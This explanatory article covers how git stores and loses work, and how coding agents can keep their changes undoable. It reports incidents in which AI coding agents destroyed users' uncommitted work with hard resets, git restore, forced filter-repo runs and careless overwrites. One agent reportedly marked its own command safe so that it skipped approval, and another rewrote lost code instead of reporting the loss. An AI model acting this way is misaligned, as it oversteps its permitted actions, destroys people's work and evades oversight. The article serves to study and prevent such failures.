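# Training coding agents to keep their work undoable with version control

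## What can git bring back, and what can it not?

Version control records successive states of a project so that people can compare them, return to an earlier one or work on several versions in parallel. Most software projects use git for this. Programmers now let language models edit their files and run git commands, often without checking each command first, and the models sometimes destroy work that nobody can recover. Developers could train a model to save the state of a project before a risky edit, work on a separate branch, and avoid commands that discard changes or replace history. How much these habits help depends on what git stores and for how long.

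A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a loop to complete a programming task. The model only produces text, and a program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. For example, when the model outputs a request to run `git status`, the harness runs the command and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. The loop ends when the model outputs a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on time or steps. The harness can also block or record commands, since every command passes through it. A git command has the same effect whether an agent or a person runs it.

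Language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection that includes a lot of git documentation. Reinforcement learning then shapes what the model does. The developer gives the model a task in an isolated copy of a project and lets it work to the end, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. A grader gives the rollout a numerical score, called the reward, which for programming tasks often depends on whether a set of tests passes. In a common version of the method, the model attempts the same task many times, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the actions in rollouts with above-average rewards for that task more probable and those in below-average rollouts less probable. If the reward depends only on the tests, a rollout that passes them gets the same reward whether or not it deletes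 somebody's notes along the way.

### Where a change can live

A git project is an ordinary folder with a hidden subfolder, `.git`, which holds the repository. The working tree is the current state of the project's files on disk. When a programmer or an agent saves a file, the change exists only in the working tree, because git has not yet made a copy.

Git first copies a file's content when you run `git add`. It stores the content in `.git` as an object called a blob, identified by a hash, a long number computed from the content. It also records in the staging area (the "index" in git's manuals) that the next commit should contain this version. `git commit` then saves a snapshot of all the tracked files by writing tree objects, which match file names to blobs, and a commit object, which points to the top tree and to the previous commit, its parent. Git never changes an object after writing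 it. Commands such as `git commit --amend` and `git rebase`, which appear to edit history, write new commits and leave the old ones in place.

An untracked file is one that nobody has ever added to git. An ignored file is an untracked file whose name matches a pattern in `.gitignore`. Ignored files usually include build output and `.env`, where many projects keep passwords and access keys.

A branch is a name for one commit. Each new commit on the branch moves the name forward, and `git reset` can move it back. `HEAD` marks the branch or commit that is checked out. A remote is another copy of the repository, usually on a server such as GitHub, and it receives commits only when somebody pushes them.

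A commit is reachable if a branch, a tag or some other name leads to it, directly or through a chain of parents. Most ways of "losing" a commit remove the name but leave the object on disk, so recovering it means finding its hash. The usual place to look is the reflog, git's local record of where each branch and `HEAD` pointed before. *Maintenance and Data Recovery*, a chapter of git's online book, gives an example in which `git reset --hard` moves a branch with five commits back to the third. `git reflog` still lists the hash of the fifth, and creating a new branch at that hash also restores the fourth, which is its parent. The example then deletes the new branch and the entire reflog. `git fsck`, which checks the object database, still reports the fifth commit as "dangling", and creating a branch at its hash restores it again.

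Repositories do not share their reflogs, as Wizard Zines' *the reflog* points out. This matters for agents in temporary machines because a fresh clone starts without the old entries, and deleting the folder that contains `.git` also deletes the reflog and every unpushed commit.

### One repository, three commands

Suppose a repository contains five pieces of work. The latest commit changes only `parser.py`. An edit to `config.py` is staged, and an edit to `README.md` is unstaged. A new folder holds an untracked file, `scripts/import.py`. The fifth piece is `.env`, which git ignores because of a `.gitignore` from a much earlier commit. After a failed first attempt, an agent tries to return to a clean state by running three commands in a row. In the first command, `HEAD~1` means the commit before the latest.

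| Piece of work | After `git reset --hard HEAD~1` | After `git clean -fd` | After `git clean -fdx` | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed edit, `parser.py` | Off the branch, still in `.git` | No change | No change | Reflog |
| Staged edit, `config.py` | Gone from disk, blob still in `.git` | No change | No change | `git fsck`, without the file name |
| Unstaged edit, `README.md` | Gone | Gone | Gone | None |
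| Untracked `scripts/import.py` | Intact | Gone | Gone | None |
| Ignored `.env` | Intact | Intact | Gone | None |

The reset moves the branch back by one commit and overwrites the tracked files with their versions from that commit. This removes the edit to `parser.py` from the branch and the working files, but `git branch rescue HEAD@{1}` recovers it. `HEAD@{1}` is reflog notation for where `HEAD` pointed before its last move. According to Git's manual for `git reset`, the command also stores the old tip as `ORIG_HEAD`, which can be used in place of `HEAD@{1}` until another command overwrites it. If the agent had left out `HEAD~1`, the branch would not have moved, and the reset would have discarded only the two uncommitted edits.

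Adam Johnson, who wrote a book on git, says in *Git: avoid reset --hard, use reset --keep instead* that `git reset --hard` throws away uncommitted changes, "which Git provides no way to recover." This is right for the edits to `README.md` but slightly too strong for those to `config.py`. `git add` had already written the staged version of `config.py` as a blob, so `git fsck` can list it as a dangling blob and `git show` with its hash prints the content. The blob has no file name, so in a busy repository somebody may have to read through dozens of blobs to find it. Any edits the programmer made to `config.py` after staging it are also gone.

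The untracked file survives the reset because the target commit has no file at that path. If it had one, git could overwrite the untracked copy. An earlier edition of Git's reset manual described untracked files in the way as "simply deleted", which is blunter than the current wording. `git clean` then deletes the file that the reset left. According to its manual, the command leaves untracked folders alone by default, so it needs `-d` to reach into `scripts/`. It also needs `-x` to remove ignored files such as `.env`. Git never held a copy of either file, so neither can be recovered through the reflog or `git fsck`.

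`git clean -fd` leaves `.env` in place only if the `.gitignore` on disk at that moment lists it. If the programmer had added that line in the morning and not committed it, the hard reset would have discarded the line. `.env` would then have been an ordinary untracked file, and even `git clean -fd` would have deleted it.

Using `git reset --keep HEAD~1` in the first step would have preserved the local changes. Git aborts the whole reset if any file with local changes differs between the current commit and the target; otherwise it leaves the local changes on disk. The last commit in the example touched only `parser.py`, so git would have taken that edit off the branch and kept the edits to `config.py` and `README.md`, though the `config.py` edit would no longer be staged. If the last commit had also touched `README.md`, the command would have stopped with an error and changed nothing. Because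 `--keep` preserves local changes, an agent that needs a clean working tree has to save them somewhere else first.

Git's built-in way to do this is `git stash push`, which saves local changes and returns the working tree to the last commit. Git's stash manual describes each entry as a regular commit, with a second commit for the state of the staging area, so a stash has the same kind of durability as other commits. By default, though, `git stash push` omits untracked and ignored files; `-u` adds the untracked ones, and `-a` adds both. `git commit -a` also leaves out new files and saves only changes to tracked ones, so it would not have saved `scripts/import.py`.

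### How long git keeps what it no longer shows

Commits that no branch reaches stay on disk until `git gc`, git's garbage collector, removes them. It first drops reflog entries past a certain age, then deletes sufficiently old objects that nothing refers to. Branches, tags, the staging area and the remaining reflog entries all count as references.

By default, git keeps a reflog entry for 90 days, or for 30 days if the current tip of the branch no longer leads to the commit (`git gc` manual, version 2.55.0, June 2026). Popular accounts differ on the figure, with Wizard Zines giving 90 days and Johnson giving 30. According to the manual, the 30-day entries usually come from `commit --amend` and `rebase`. A commit lost to a hard reset falls under the same rule, so 30 days is the safe figure for a programmer who wants to recover a lost commit.

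By default, garbage collection can delete an object without any reference, such as the blob of the staged `config.py` or a dropped stash, two weeks after git last wrote or refreshed it. (The online book gives this period as "a few months", which does not match the current default.) A stash from last month can therefore disappear at the first collection after somebody drops it.

Git collects garbage automatically when a repository has grown enough, not on a timer. Many everyday commands check for this, and the default threshold is about 6,700 loose objects or more than 50 packs, the compressed files into which git gathers objects. A small repository may go years without reaching either number. Anyone with access can also delete unreachable commits immediately by running `git reflog expire --expire=now --all` followed by `git gc --prune=now`.

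### The risky commands

The periods in the table assume default settings, and they apply to the repository in which the command ran.

| Command | What goes missing | What still recovers it | For how long by default | Safer alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `git reset --hard` | Uncommitted changes to tracked files; commits past the target | Reflog for commits; `git fsck` for staged content; nothing for unstaged edits | 30 days for commits; two weeks for staged content | `git reset --keep`; `git revert` for commits that others already have |
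| `git checkout -- <file>`, `git restore <file>` | Unstaged edits to that file | Nothing | None | Commit or stash the file first |
| `git clean -f`, `-fd`, `-fdx` | Untracked files; with `-x` also ignored ones | Nothing | None | `git clean -n` to preview; `git stash push -u`, or `-a` with ignored files |
| `git stash drop`, `git stash clear` | Stash entries | The hash, from the terminal or `git fsck --unreachable` | Two weeks from when git wrote the entry | `git stash apply`, which keeps the entry |
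| `git branch -D` | The branch name, and commits that only it reached | Reflog of `HEAD`, if this repository had the branch checked out; otherwise `git fsck` | 30 days by reflog | `git branch -d`, which deletes only merged branches |
| `git commit --amend` | The earlier version of the last commit | Reflog | 30 days | A new commit on top |
| `git rebase` | The earlier versions of the moved commits | Reflog | 30 days | A backup branch at the old tip first; `git revert` to undo a single commit |
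| `git filter-repo` | The original history of every branch and tag; uncommitted changes | Nothing in the same repository | None | A fresh clone; `--refs`; a `git bundle` file stored elsewhere |
| `git push --force` | Commits on the remote branch that the local branch lacks | Any clone that has fetched them | Depends on the clones and the host | `git push --force-with-lease --force-if-includes` |

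Two of the irreversible commands in the table look harmless. `git restore` even appears as a suggestion in the ordinary output of `git status`, where a hint says it will "discard changes in working directory", as an example from the programming tutorial site Baeldung shows. An agent that runs `git status` therefore has a destructive command in its input, with the correct syntax. `git checkout --force`, which switches branches, also discards local changes, along with any untracked files in the way, according to a documentation patch by Newren, a git contributor. `git clean` does have a safeguard, since by default it will not run without `-f` or the preview option `-n`, according to Git's manual. But `-f` is only one letter, and nearly every published example of the command includes it.

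Git's manual warns that the normal safety mechanisms do not cover a dropped stash, but it gives a `git fsck` recipe that searches for unreachable merge commits with "WIP" in their message. The drop command also prints the hash of the removed stash, and Baeldung recommends looking there first. If the harness records command output, that hash is more likely to be found after an agent drops a stash than after a person does so and closes the terminal. Running `git stash apply` with the hash restores the changes.

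`git revert` undoes a commit by adding a new commit with the opposite changes. This keeps the full history, and the revert is also easy to undo. `git revert` is the right tool once other people have the commit.

A force push is different from the rest because the loss happens on another machine. The local reflog helps only if the missing commits were once in the local repository, and the commits at risk are mostly ones that a colleague pushed in the meantime. With `--force-with-lease`, the push goes through only if the remote branch still matches the local repository's last record of it. A background fetch can update that record even if no one has looked at the new commits, so `--force-with-lease` should be combined with `--force-if-includes`, which checks that the local branch has incorporated them.

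### Why a backup branch does not survive filter-repo

A backup branch is a good precaution against most of the commands above. `git branch backup` creates a second name for the current commit. If `main` is later rebased, git writes new commits and moves `main` to them, but `backup` still points to the old ones and keeps them reachable as long as it exists.

`git filter-repo` is a separate tool for rewriting an entire history, for example to remove a password from every commit that contains it. A backup branch that kept the old commits would still contain the password, so the tool rewrites all branches, including `backup`. Its manual, Ubuntu's *git-filter-repo*, lists the steps. After a safety check and some preparation, the tool exports the commits of all branches and tags, filters them and imports the results as new commits. It then deletes leftover names and runs `git reset --hard`, after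 which only the reflog still leads to the original commits. Finally, it runs `git reflog expire --expire=now --all` to remove the reflog entries and `git gc --prune=now` to delete the original objects, so `git fsck` can't find them either.

The main protection is a safety check at the start, which aborts the tool unless the repository looks like a fresh clone, on the assumption that a fresh clone has an original somewhere else. `--force` skips this check. In *How I recovered code that Claude lost*, a developer describes how Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code made a backup branch, then used `--force` to skip the check, and both branches ended up on the same rewritten commit.

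The option `--refs` restricts the rewrite to the branches it names. It also turns off the two final steps, so a backup branch outside the list survives and the reflog stays usable. The hard reset still runs, so uncommitted changes are still at risk. A copy that the tool cannot reach has to be outside the repository. The command `git bundle create ../backup.bundle --all` writes the commits of every branch and tag to a single file in the parent folder. Like a push to a remote, a bundle contains only committed work.

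Git can usually recover committed work for as long as some branch leads to it, and for about a month after that. It usually cannot recover work that was never committed.

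## How do coding agents lose work in a repository?

Most of the losses that programmers have described on forums, blogs and bug trackers involve uncommitted work. In most of these accounts, the agent was trying to do something ordinary. It was undoing a failed attempt, keeping a file out of a commit, repairing a collision between parallel agents, removing a file from the history, or bringing in code from another copy of the project.

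### Undoing a failed attempt

In January 2026, Jeff Kelling filed issue 17190 in Claude Code's public bug tracker. StudioMeyer's tutorial *Safe AI rollback, never let Claude run git reset --hard for you* describes the incident second-hand. Kelling asked the agent to undo something without saying exactly what, the agent ran `git reset --hard`, and hours of work disappeared. According to the tutorial, Anthropic acknowledged the report.

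A programmer who tells an agent to "undo that" usually wants the project as it was before the agent's last edits. Git has no snapshot of that state unless somebody committed it. Suppose the programmer commits at 9:00, writes code until 11:00, asks the agent to change a function, and at 11:10 asks it to undo the change. A hard reset returns the tracked files to their 9:00 state, discarding two hours of the programmer's work along with ten minutes of the agent's. If somebody had committed at 11:00, before the agent's first edit, the same reset would have discarded only the agent's work.

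*Antigravity is ....., pretends it panics* is a user's account of a similar loss in Antigravity, Google's code editor with a built-in agent. The agent ran `git checkout` to discard bad code it had generated, which also destroyed the user's uncommitted work. When the user asked about this, the agent said it had marked the command as safe to run automatically and so skipped the approval prompt. A language model generates explanations of its earlier behaviour afresh and they can be wrong, so the stated motive is weak evidence. A session log could confirm whether the agent marked the command as safe.

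Agents can also lose work by following published advice. StudioMeyer lists `git checkout <commit> -- <file>` as a safe alternative and includes it in a rule for users to give to their agents, but this command overwrites uncommitted edits, just as `git checkout -- <file>` does. The loss would be limited to one file instead of the whole project.

### Keeping a file out of a commit

Cursor is another code editor with a built-in agent. In *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox*, a user on its forum describes editing ten tracked files and wanting to commit only some. The user pasted the output of `git status` into the chat and told the agent which files not to commit. The agent ran `git restore Biblio/ref.bib`, which replaced a bibliography file with its last committed version and erased several new entries. Neither git nor Cursor's own history had a copy of them.

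Leaving an unstaged file out of a commit takes no command. If the file is already staged, `git restore --staged Biblio/ref.bib` unstages it without changing the copy on disk. Without `--staged`, the command discards edits on disk. The agent may have confused the two forms or picked up the `git restore` hint that `git status` prints, which the user had probably pasted in, but the report doesn't show which.

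A commit on the current branch would have gone against the user's request. The agent could have run `git stash push -- Biblio/ref.bib` instead. The file on disk would have looked the same as it did after `git restore`, but the entries would have been saved in a stash. After seeing a screenshot, a Cursor employee confirmed that the agent had run `git restore` and called this a known issue. Another user objected that it wasn't a bug because the command had executed successfully. Git did work correctly, which is why no error message warned anyone.

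### Several agents in one folder

Cursor's agent can start subagents, which work on different parts of a task at the same time. The report *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens* describes a case in a version of Cursor from late July 2026. A user with a lot of uncommitted work in a Java desktop application asked the agent to restructure the code in several parts and not to stop until it had finished them all. The agent started several subagents in the same working tree, and they overwrote each other's edits.

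Such collisions can happen without any git command. Two subagents read the same file, the first writes its change, and the second overwrites it with a version based on the old text. Git never stored the first change, so it is lost. In the Cursor case, the attempted repair made the damage worse. The user says the recovery commands were `git reset --hard` and "`git clean`-style cleanup", but provides no log of them. The cleanup removed earlier uncommitted features and a set of policy files for AI tools that had never been in git. The agent then began rewriting the lost code instead of stopping to report the loss.

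One commit just before the agent started the subagents would have protected the user's earlier work, provided it included the new files. A hard reset to the latest commit would then have restored that work, and `git clean` would have left the policy files alone because git would have been tracking them. The commit would not have stopped the subagents from overwriting each other's work. To prevent that, each subagent needs its own folder. `git worktree add` can create one as an additional working tree, usually with its own branch, that shares the same repository.

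Cursor's staff attributed the loss to subagents sharing one working tree with nothing to coordinate which could write where, and to the Auto-Run setting, which let the agent run terminal commands without asking. The rules the user had written for the agent did not prevent the loss.

### Rewriting the history

*How I recovered code that Claude lost* describes an agent losing code that was already committed. The developer had asked Claude Code to remove a file from the project's entire history. The agent made a backup branch, then ran `git filter-repo --force` and named one file and one folder with `--path`. It added `--invert-paths`, which keeps everything except the named paths, and `--commit-callback`, which runs a script on every commit. Afterwards only 7 of about 32 commits remained, and the project's tests would no longer start. The agent reported the loss itself and blamed combining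 two filtering operations without checking how they would interact. As the previous section explained, the tool had also rewritten the backup branch and deleted the original objects.

Only a copy outside the repository, such as a remote or a `git bundle` file, would have saved the history, but the developer had never pushed the code anywhere. The developer calls this a series of operator errors and does not blame the agent alone.

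The developer recovered the files, most of them in full, after a few hours of work with Claude Code's logs. Claude Code logs every session, including the text of the files it writes and many of those it reads. The developer then spent three days building a tool that also replays the logged git commands in order. In tests on three projects whose original history still existed, eight of nine runs succeeded, and the rebuilt repositories matched the originals byte for byte. The method works only for projects that Claude Code created from start to finish. It would not have recovered the bibliography entries in the Cursor case, because a person had added them.

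### Overwriting files without a destructive git command

A user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lost months of work on a project almost a year old, according to *Codex overwrote months of my local project work*. The local folder held the newest version, and a public repository held one that was months older. The user gave Codex a link to the repository, said that the code there was outdated, and asked whether it could "update from that / use it". Codex copied the old repository into the project, replacing the local work. The user had chosen the permission mode "Approve for me", in which Codex asks for approval only for actions it detects as potentially unsafe.

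The request was ambiguous, since updating from a repository can mean taking its code, but the user had also said which version was older. The safe step was to clone the public repository into a separate folder and compare the two versions there. Committing the local work just before copying would also have saved it, as long as the copying left `.git` in place. The user later searched the reflog, the stash, lost objects, the editor's history and the disk, and found nothing useful. Either nobody had committed the newer work, or Codex replaced `.git` along with the files. In the second case, only a copy outside the folder would have helped, and there was none.

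*Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files* describes an agent that lost work through an ordinary batch edit. The agent ran a Python command equivalent to `open(path, "w").write(transform(open(path, "r").read()))`. Python opens the file for writing first, which empties it, and then reads it, so the command transformed empty text and wrote back almost nothing. This happened to about 54 files. The editor's undo function had no visible effect, and the user had to restore the project from git, which didn't have the uncommitted work. A commit before the batch edit would have saved that work. A safeguard that only looks for dangerous git commands would have missed the Python command.

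### When the agent did not do it

Claude Code issue 40710 looked much better documented than any of these cases. The reporter had found more than 95 hard resets in the reflog, at exact ten-minute intervals over 36 hours, and blamed Claude Code. On 29 March 2026, mthwsjc_ (2026) posted the claim to the discussion site Hacker News in *Claude Code runs Git reset –hard origin/main against project repo*. The next day, Pico (2026) repeated it as fact in *Claude Code's git reset --hard Problem Is Bigger Than a Bug* and drew lessons from it about agents acting without authorization.

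The reporter then posted a correction in the GitHub issue. The cause was a tool the reporter had built and was running locally for testing, which reset the folder to match the remote each time it checked for changes. A Hacker News commenter had already written that Claude Code contained no code for running this command, but wrongly guessed that the reporter had told the agent to repeat a task every ten minutes.

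The reflog was accurate. A reflog entry contains the old and new commit, the time, the configured user's name and a short description of the operation, but not the program that made the change. The 95 entries proved that something was resetting the repository, and people inferred the cause from what they already believed about agents.

*Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD* describes a loss that the editor, rather than the agent, appears to have caused. About two and a half hours into a session, with more than 25 modified files, all uncommitted changes vanished from the working tree, and the agent continued without them. Cursor's staff replied in the thread that an internal operation of the editor appeared to have run the git commands because of a bug, and that `git stash pop` should recover the changes. Training the model would not prevent this kind of loss, because the model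 does not choose the command.

The other reports differ in how firmly they establish what the agent did.

| Loss | Who describes it | Support for blaming the agent | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard reset after "undo" (issue 17190) | StudioMeyer, second-hand | Anthropic's acknowledgement, according to the tutorial | The user's exact request |
| `git restore` on a bibliography | The user | Cursor's staff saw a screenshot and confirmed it | Why the model chose the command |
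| Parallel subagents | The user | Cursor's staff accepted the account and explained it | Which recovery commands ran |
| History rewrite | The user | The command and the agent's own message | How the two filters interacted |
| Outdated clone | The user | The user's account alone | The commands, and whether git ever held the newer work |

In each of the three Cursor threads, staff describe the problem as known or as something they have seen before. The company sees far more reports than any one user does, so these remarks are better evidence of a recurring problem than another angry post would be, although they don't show how often it happens.

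### How often does it happen?

No study seems to count lost repository work across a known number of sessions. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They collected 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 repositories and used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. After a second check, 16,118 episodes remained. In about 90.5% of these, the developer lost only effort or trust. In 8.4%, the agent did damage that was easy to reverse, and in eleven episodes (0.07%), it did damage that was hard to reverse.

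The eleven examples of hard-to-reverse damage include an agent that rewrote git history and deleted uncommitted work, and another that finalized a release without confirmation. Five of the examples mainly affected something outside the project, so perhaps half concern a repository.

Eleven episodes in 20,574 sessions is about one in 1,900, if each happened in a different session. At that rate, a programmer who starts ten sessions a day, 250 days a year, would run into serious damage of some kind a little more than once a year. The true figure could be much higher or lower.

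The study by Tang and colleagues counts only damage that a developer complained about in the chat, so it misses developers who notice a missing file the next day or close the session without complaining. The sample also includes only people who chose to publish their sessions. The severity labels are somewhat unreliable too. When Tang and colleagues compared the language model's labels with those of human experts on 100 random episodes, the two agreed on severity in 64% of them. At a rate of 0.07%, a sample of 100 would be unlikely to contain even one case of hard-to-reverse damage, so the comparison provides almost no evidence of how well the model recognizes it.

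Counting commands gives a much larger number. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) analyses 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of agent sessions that also supplied part of Tang and colleagues' data. Of the 355,942 actions in these sessions, 1,148 matched a pattern for irreversible commands such as forced pushes, hard resets and recursive deletes. That is 0.3% of actions, or on average about one for every five sessions. Most of these commands may well have been harmless, because agents also delete build folders and reset working trees with no changes. Some probably destroyed work that nobody mentioned in the chat, but the two studies together cannot show how many.

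Collections of incidents and bug reports are less useful for estimating how often agents lose work, because they don't count the sessions in which nothing went wrong. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, written for the data-security company Cyera, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) reviewed 7,246 public reports of AI incidents and counted 65 cases of deletion and code destruction, although their chart gives 69. This category mixes wiped git histories with dropped databases, such as the one at the software company PocketOS. They found 27 cases of damage of any kind by AI agents from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December. They attribute the rise to agents receiving more freedom to act, but growth in the number of users would have the same effect. They also acknowledge that dramatic incidents are overrepresented in their data.

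*Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026) has a different bias. It examines closed bug reports for Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, including 2,343 for Claude Code. The researchers removed reports they attributed to user misuse or configuration errors. This is sensible in a study of software defects, and it would exclude a mistake like issue 40710. But it could also exclude a report from a user who said "undo that" and lost a morning's work, if the researchers blamed the request.

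Researchers may now be able to count how often agents lose work. *SWE-chat* (2026) now covers almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories and records the agents' commands. Its users had all opted into a tool that links their sessions to commits, so they may lose less work than other programmers. The harder problem is that a transcript can show a hard reset without showing what was in the working tree, unless the agent ran `git status` just before. Researchers would need a snapshot of the project from before each risky command, which the programmers in these reports also needed to recover their work.

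## What would an agent that keeps its work undoable do?

An agent could take such a snapshot itself with existing git commands. Saving in advance is one of three separate habits, along with leaving other people's changes alone and undoing its own changes without touching anything else. An agent that never runs `git reset --hard` may still overwrite a file that nobody has saved in git, and an agent that saves before every edit may still respond to "undo that" by discarding a morning of the user's work.

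For a task in a folder where a person is also working, the whole procedure would look like this:

1. Run `git status` before the first edit and note the branch, the staged and unstaged changes, and the untracked files.
2. Treat every change already there as the user's, along with any later change that the agent did not make.
3. Save a recovery point that includes untracked files, and save another before each risky step, such as a batch edit.
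4. Work on a separate branch, or in a separate working tree if somebody else is editing the same folder.
5. Make one commit for each logical change, and stage only the agent's own edits.
6. Undo a committed change with `git revert`, and an uncommitted one by reversing the agent's own diff.
7. Do not amend, rebase or force-push commits that other people may have, unless the user asks for exactly that.

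Developers already ask for parts of this in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every task. In the prompt from its *GPT-5-Codex Prompting Guide* (2025), OpenAI tells the model never to revert changes it did not make, and to stop and ask if unexpected changes appear. The prompt in *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI's guide to a later model, keeps both rules and also bans `git commit --amend`, `git reset --hard` and `git checkout --` unless the user wants them. Neither prompt includes step 3, so an accident like the Antigravity batch edit could still destroy uncommitted work.

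Step 2 is harder than it sounds because the model's input contains the edits it made directly, but a formatter it ran may have changed forty files it never opened. If the agent takes a snapshot before and after each step, the difference is exactly what the step changed, as long as nobody else edited the folder in between.

In step 4, a branch gives less separation than a separate working tree. `git switch -c agent/parser` changes where new commits go, but the agent still edits the same files on disk that the user has open. `git worktree add -b agent/parser ../project-agent` gives the agent a second folder, which starts from the latest commit. It lacks the user's uncommitted edits, `.env` and any installed packages that git ignores, so the tests may not run there at first. The agent can include the uncommitted edits by starting the worktree from a snapshot, but they then become part of the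 new branch's history.

Some products enforce part of the separation. The *Prompting* page of OpenAI's Codex documentation advises against letting two threads modify the same files, and Codex gives each cloud thread its own clone. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how the web version of Claude Code sends all GitHub traffic through a proxy, which checks that the agent pushes only to the configured branch.

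### A snapshot that leaves the user's branch alone

The following commands save the whole project, including new files, without changing the current branch, the staging area or any file on disk:

```
tmp=$(mktemp -d)
cp "$(git rev-parse --git-path index)" "$tmp/index"
GIT_INDEX_FILE="$tmp/index" git add -A
tree=$(GIT_INDEX_FILE="$tmp/index" git write-tree)
snap=$(git commit-tree "$tree" -p HEAD -m "before edit 1")
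git update-ref refs/agent/before-1 "$snap"
rm -r "$tmp"
```

The staging area is a file in `.git`, and the first two lines copy it to a temporary folder. Setting `GIT_INDEX_FILE` makes git use the copy, so `git add -A` records every modified, deleted and new file there. (If the temporary file started empty, the snapshot would lose any tracked file that matches a line in `.gitignore`, because `git add -A` would skip it.) `git write-tree` then saves the copy's contents as a tree object, and `git commit-tree` creates a commit from that tree with the current `HEAD` as its parent.

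`git update-ref` gives the commit a name, such as `refs/agent/before-1`, which protects it from garbage collection. Git treats this name as a reference like any branch, but `git branch` doesn't list it and an ordinary `git push` doesn't send it. The snapshot stays until somebody deletes the name or the whole `.git` folder. To get one file back, the agent can run `git restore --source=refs/agent/before-1 -- README.md`. This command overwrites the version on disk, so the agent should take another snapshot first.

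The recipe leaves out ignored files such as `.env`. It also saves each file as it is on disk, so it misses any staged version that differs from the one on disk. A stash keeps staged versions in an extra commit. An agent can do the same by saving the real staging area with `git write-tree` and `git commit-tree`, then making that commit a second parent of the snapshot.

`git stash create` builds a stash commit without touching the files. It is much shorter than the steps above, but it leaves out files that git does not track. Shpilkin (2025), in *A cross between 'git stash create' and 'git stash push --include-untracked'?*, describes a script meant to record the project before every build with one line, `git update-ref --create-reflog refs/build $(git stash create)`. The script missed new source files that the build used but git did not yet track. Shpilkin read git's source code and found that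 `create` always passes zero for the setting that includes untracked files.

Adding `-u` to `git stash create` doesn't make it store untracked files. According to Git's manual for version 2.56, from September 2026, `push` and `save` store untracked files with `-u`, but `create` accepts only a message. The existing code, which appears in a patch by Bhojani (2026), in *stash*, joins everything after `create` into that message. `git stash create -u` therefore runs without an error and produces a stash with the message "-u" and no untracked files. If new files are the only changes, the command creates no stash and prints nothing. An agent that ignored the empty output would carry on without a recovery point.

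For years, users have wanted `git stash create` to include untracked files. Melnikovas (2019) asked for this on git's mailing list in *Allow `git stash create` to include untracked changes*, and Bhojani's patch would add the option. Patrick Steinhardt, replying to Shpilkin, explained that passing the option along isn't enough, because the function that saves untracked files modifies the repository's own staging area. Running `git stash push -u` and then `git stash apply` saves everything except ignored files, but it briefly removes the changes from disk. This causes Bhojani's development tools to start a rebuild or ask to reload files, and it would be more disruptive in a folder where somebody is typing.

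### Undoing the agent's edit and keeping the user's

Suppose the last commit contains a file `settings.py` with four lines:

```
timeout = 30
retries = 3
cache = "disk"
log_level = "info"
```

The user changes the timeout to 60 and does not commit. The agent saves `refs/agent/before-1`, changes the log level to `"debug"` and saves `refs/agent/after-1`. The user then asks it to undo its change.

| Setting | Last commit | After the user's edit | After the agent's edit | After `git restore settings.py` | After reversing the agent's diff |
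|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `timeout` | 30 | 60 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| `log_level` | info | info | debug | info | info |

`git restore` returns the file to the last commit and destroys the user's edit. To reverse only its own diff, the agent runs this from the project's top folder:

```
git diff refs/agent/before-1 refs/agent/after-1 -- settings.py | git apply --reverse
```

Both snapshots contain `timeout = 60`, so the diff between them contains only the change to the log level. Without the file name, the same command undoes the whole step. It also deletes files that the agent created in that step, but only if they still contain exactly what the agent wrote, which makes it much safer than `git clean`.

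`git apply` also requires the unchanged lines around an edit to match, by default up to three on each side. If the user changes `retries` to 5 after the agent's edit, the command fails, even though the two edits are on different lines. A three-way merge can handle this. The agent gives `git merge-file` the file on disk, the "after" version as the common starting point and the "before" version. Git then combines the user's later changes with the undo, giving a timeout of 60, 5 retries and the log level `"info"`.

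If the user and the agent have both edited the same line, the result of undoing the agent's edit depends on who edited last. Suppose the user changes the timeout from 30 to 60 and the agent then changes it to 90. Reversing the agent's diff restores the user's value of 60. But if the agent changes 30 to 90 and the user then changes 90 to 120, `git apply` can't find the line with 90, so it stops without changing anything. `git merge-file` writes both 120 and 30 into the file between conflict markers. Nothing in Git shows whether the user chose 120 independently or only because the agent had already raised the value. The agent should leave 120 in place, undo its other edits and ask the user about the timeout.

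`git revert` performs a similar merge for a committed change, but it stops if it would overwrite uncommitted edits. If the agent had committed its new log level while the user's timeout was still uncommitted, `git revert` would have failed, and the agent would have needed the reverse diff anyway. To commit only its own edit to a shared file, the agent can stage it by piping the diff between the two snapshots to `git apply --cached --3way`, since `git add settings.py` would also stage the user's timeout.

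### Should an agent commit without being asked?

Several products forbid the agent to commit unless the user asks. *Claude Code default git instructions* (david-crespo, 2026) contains the git section extracted from the system prompt of Claude Code version 2.1.69. It tells the model to commit only on request, because "otherwise the user will feel that you are being too proactive". Tech Dev Notes' *gpt_5_1_prompt.md*, a copy of a prompt shipped with version 0.152.0 of Codex CLI, the terminal version of Codex, rules out both commits and new branches without an explicit request, though the model may offer to commit as a next step. A change to the open-source agent opencode, recorded as opencode's *tweak*, added a similar rule on commits. An agent that followed steps 4 and 5 on its own initiative would break at least one default instruction in each of these tools.

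OpenAI gave the opposite instruction for the first cloud version of Codex. The system message printed in *Introducing Codex* (2025) requires the model to commit its changes and leave the working tree clean, and forbids it to create branches or amend existing commits. The difference makes sense because the cloud agent works in an isolated copy that no user is editing, and the user reviews the commit before merging it. On the user's own computer, committing hides the agent's changes from `git diff`, which many programmers use to review them. A plain `git commit` also includes whatever the user had already staged, so half-finished work can end up in a commit with the agent's message.

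A private snapshot avoids these problems because `git status` and `git diff` print the same output before and after it. It is closer to an editor's autosave than to a commit on `main`. But `git commit-tree` creates a commit, and a model that follows "never commit" literally might refuse to run it. A developer who wants snapshots can avoid this by explicitly permitting them in the prompt.

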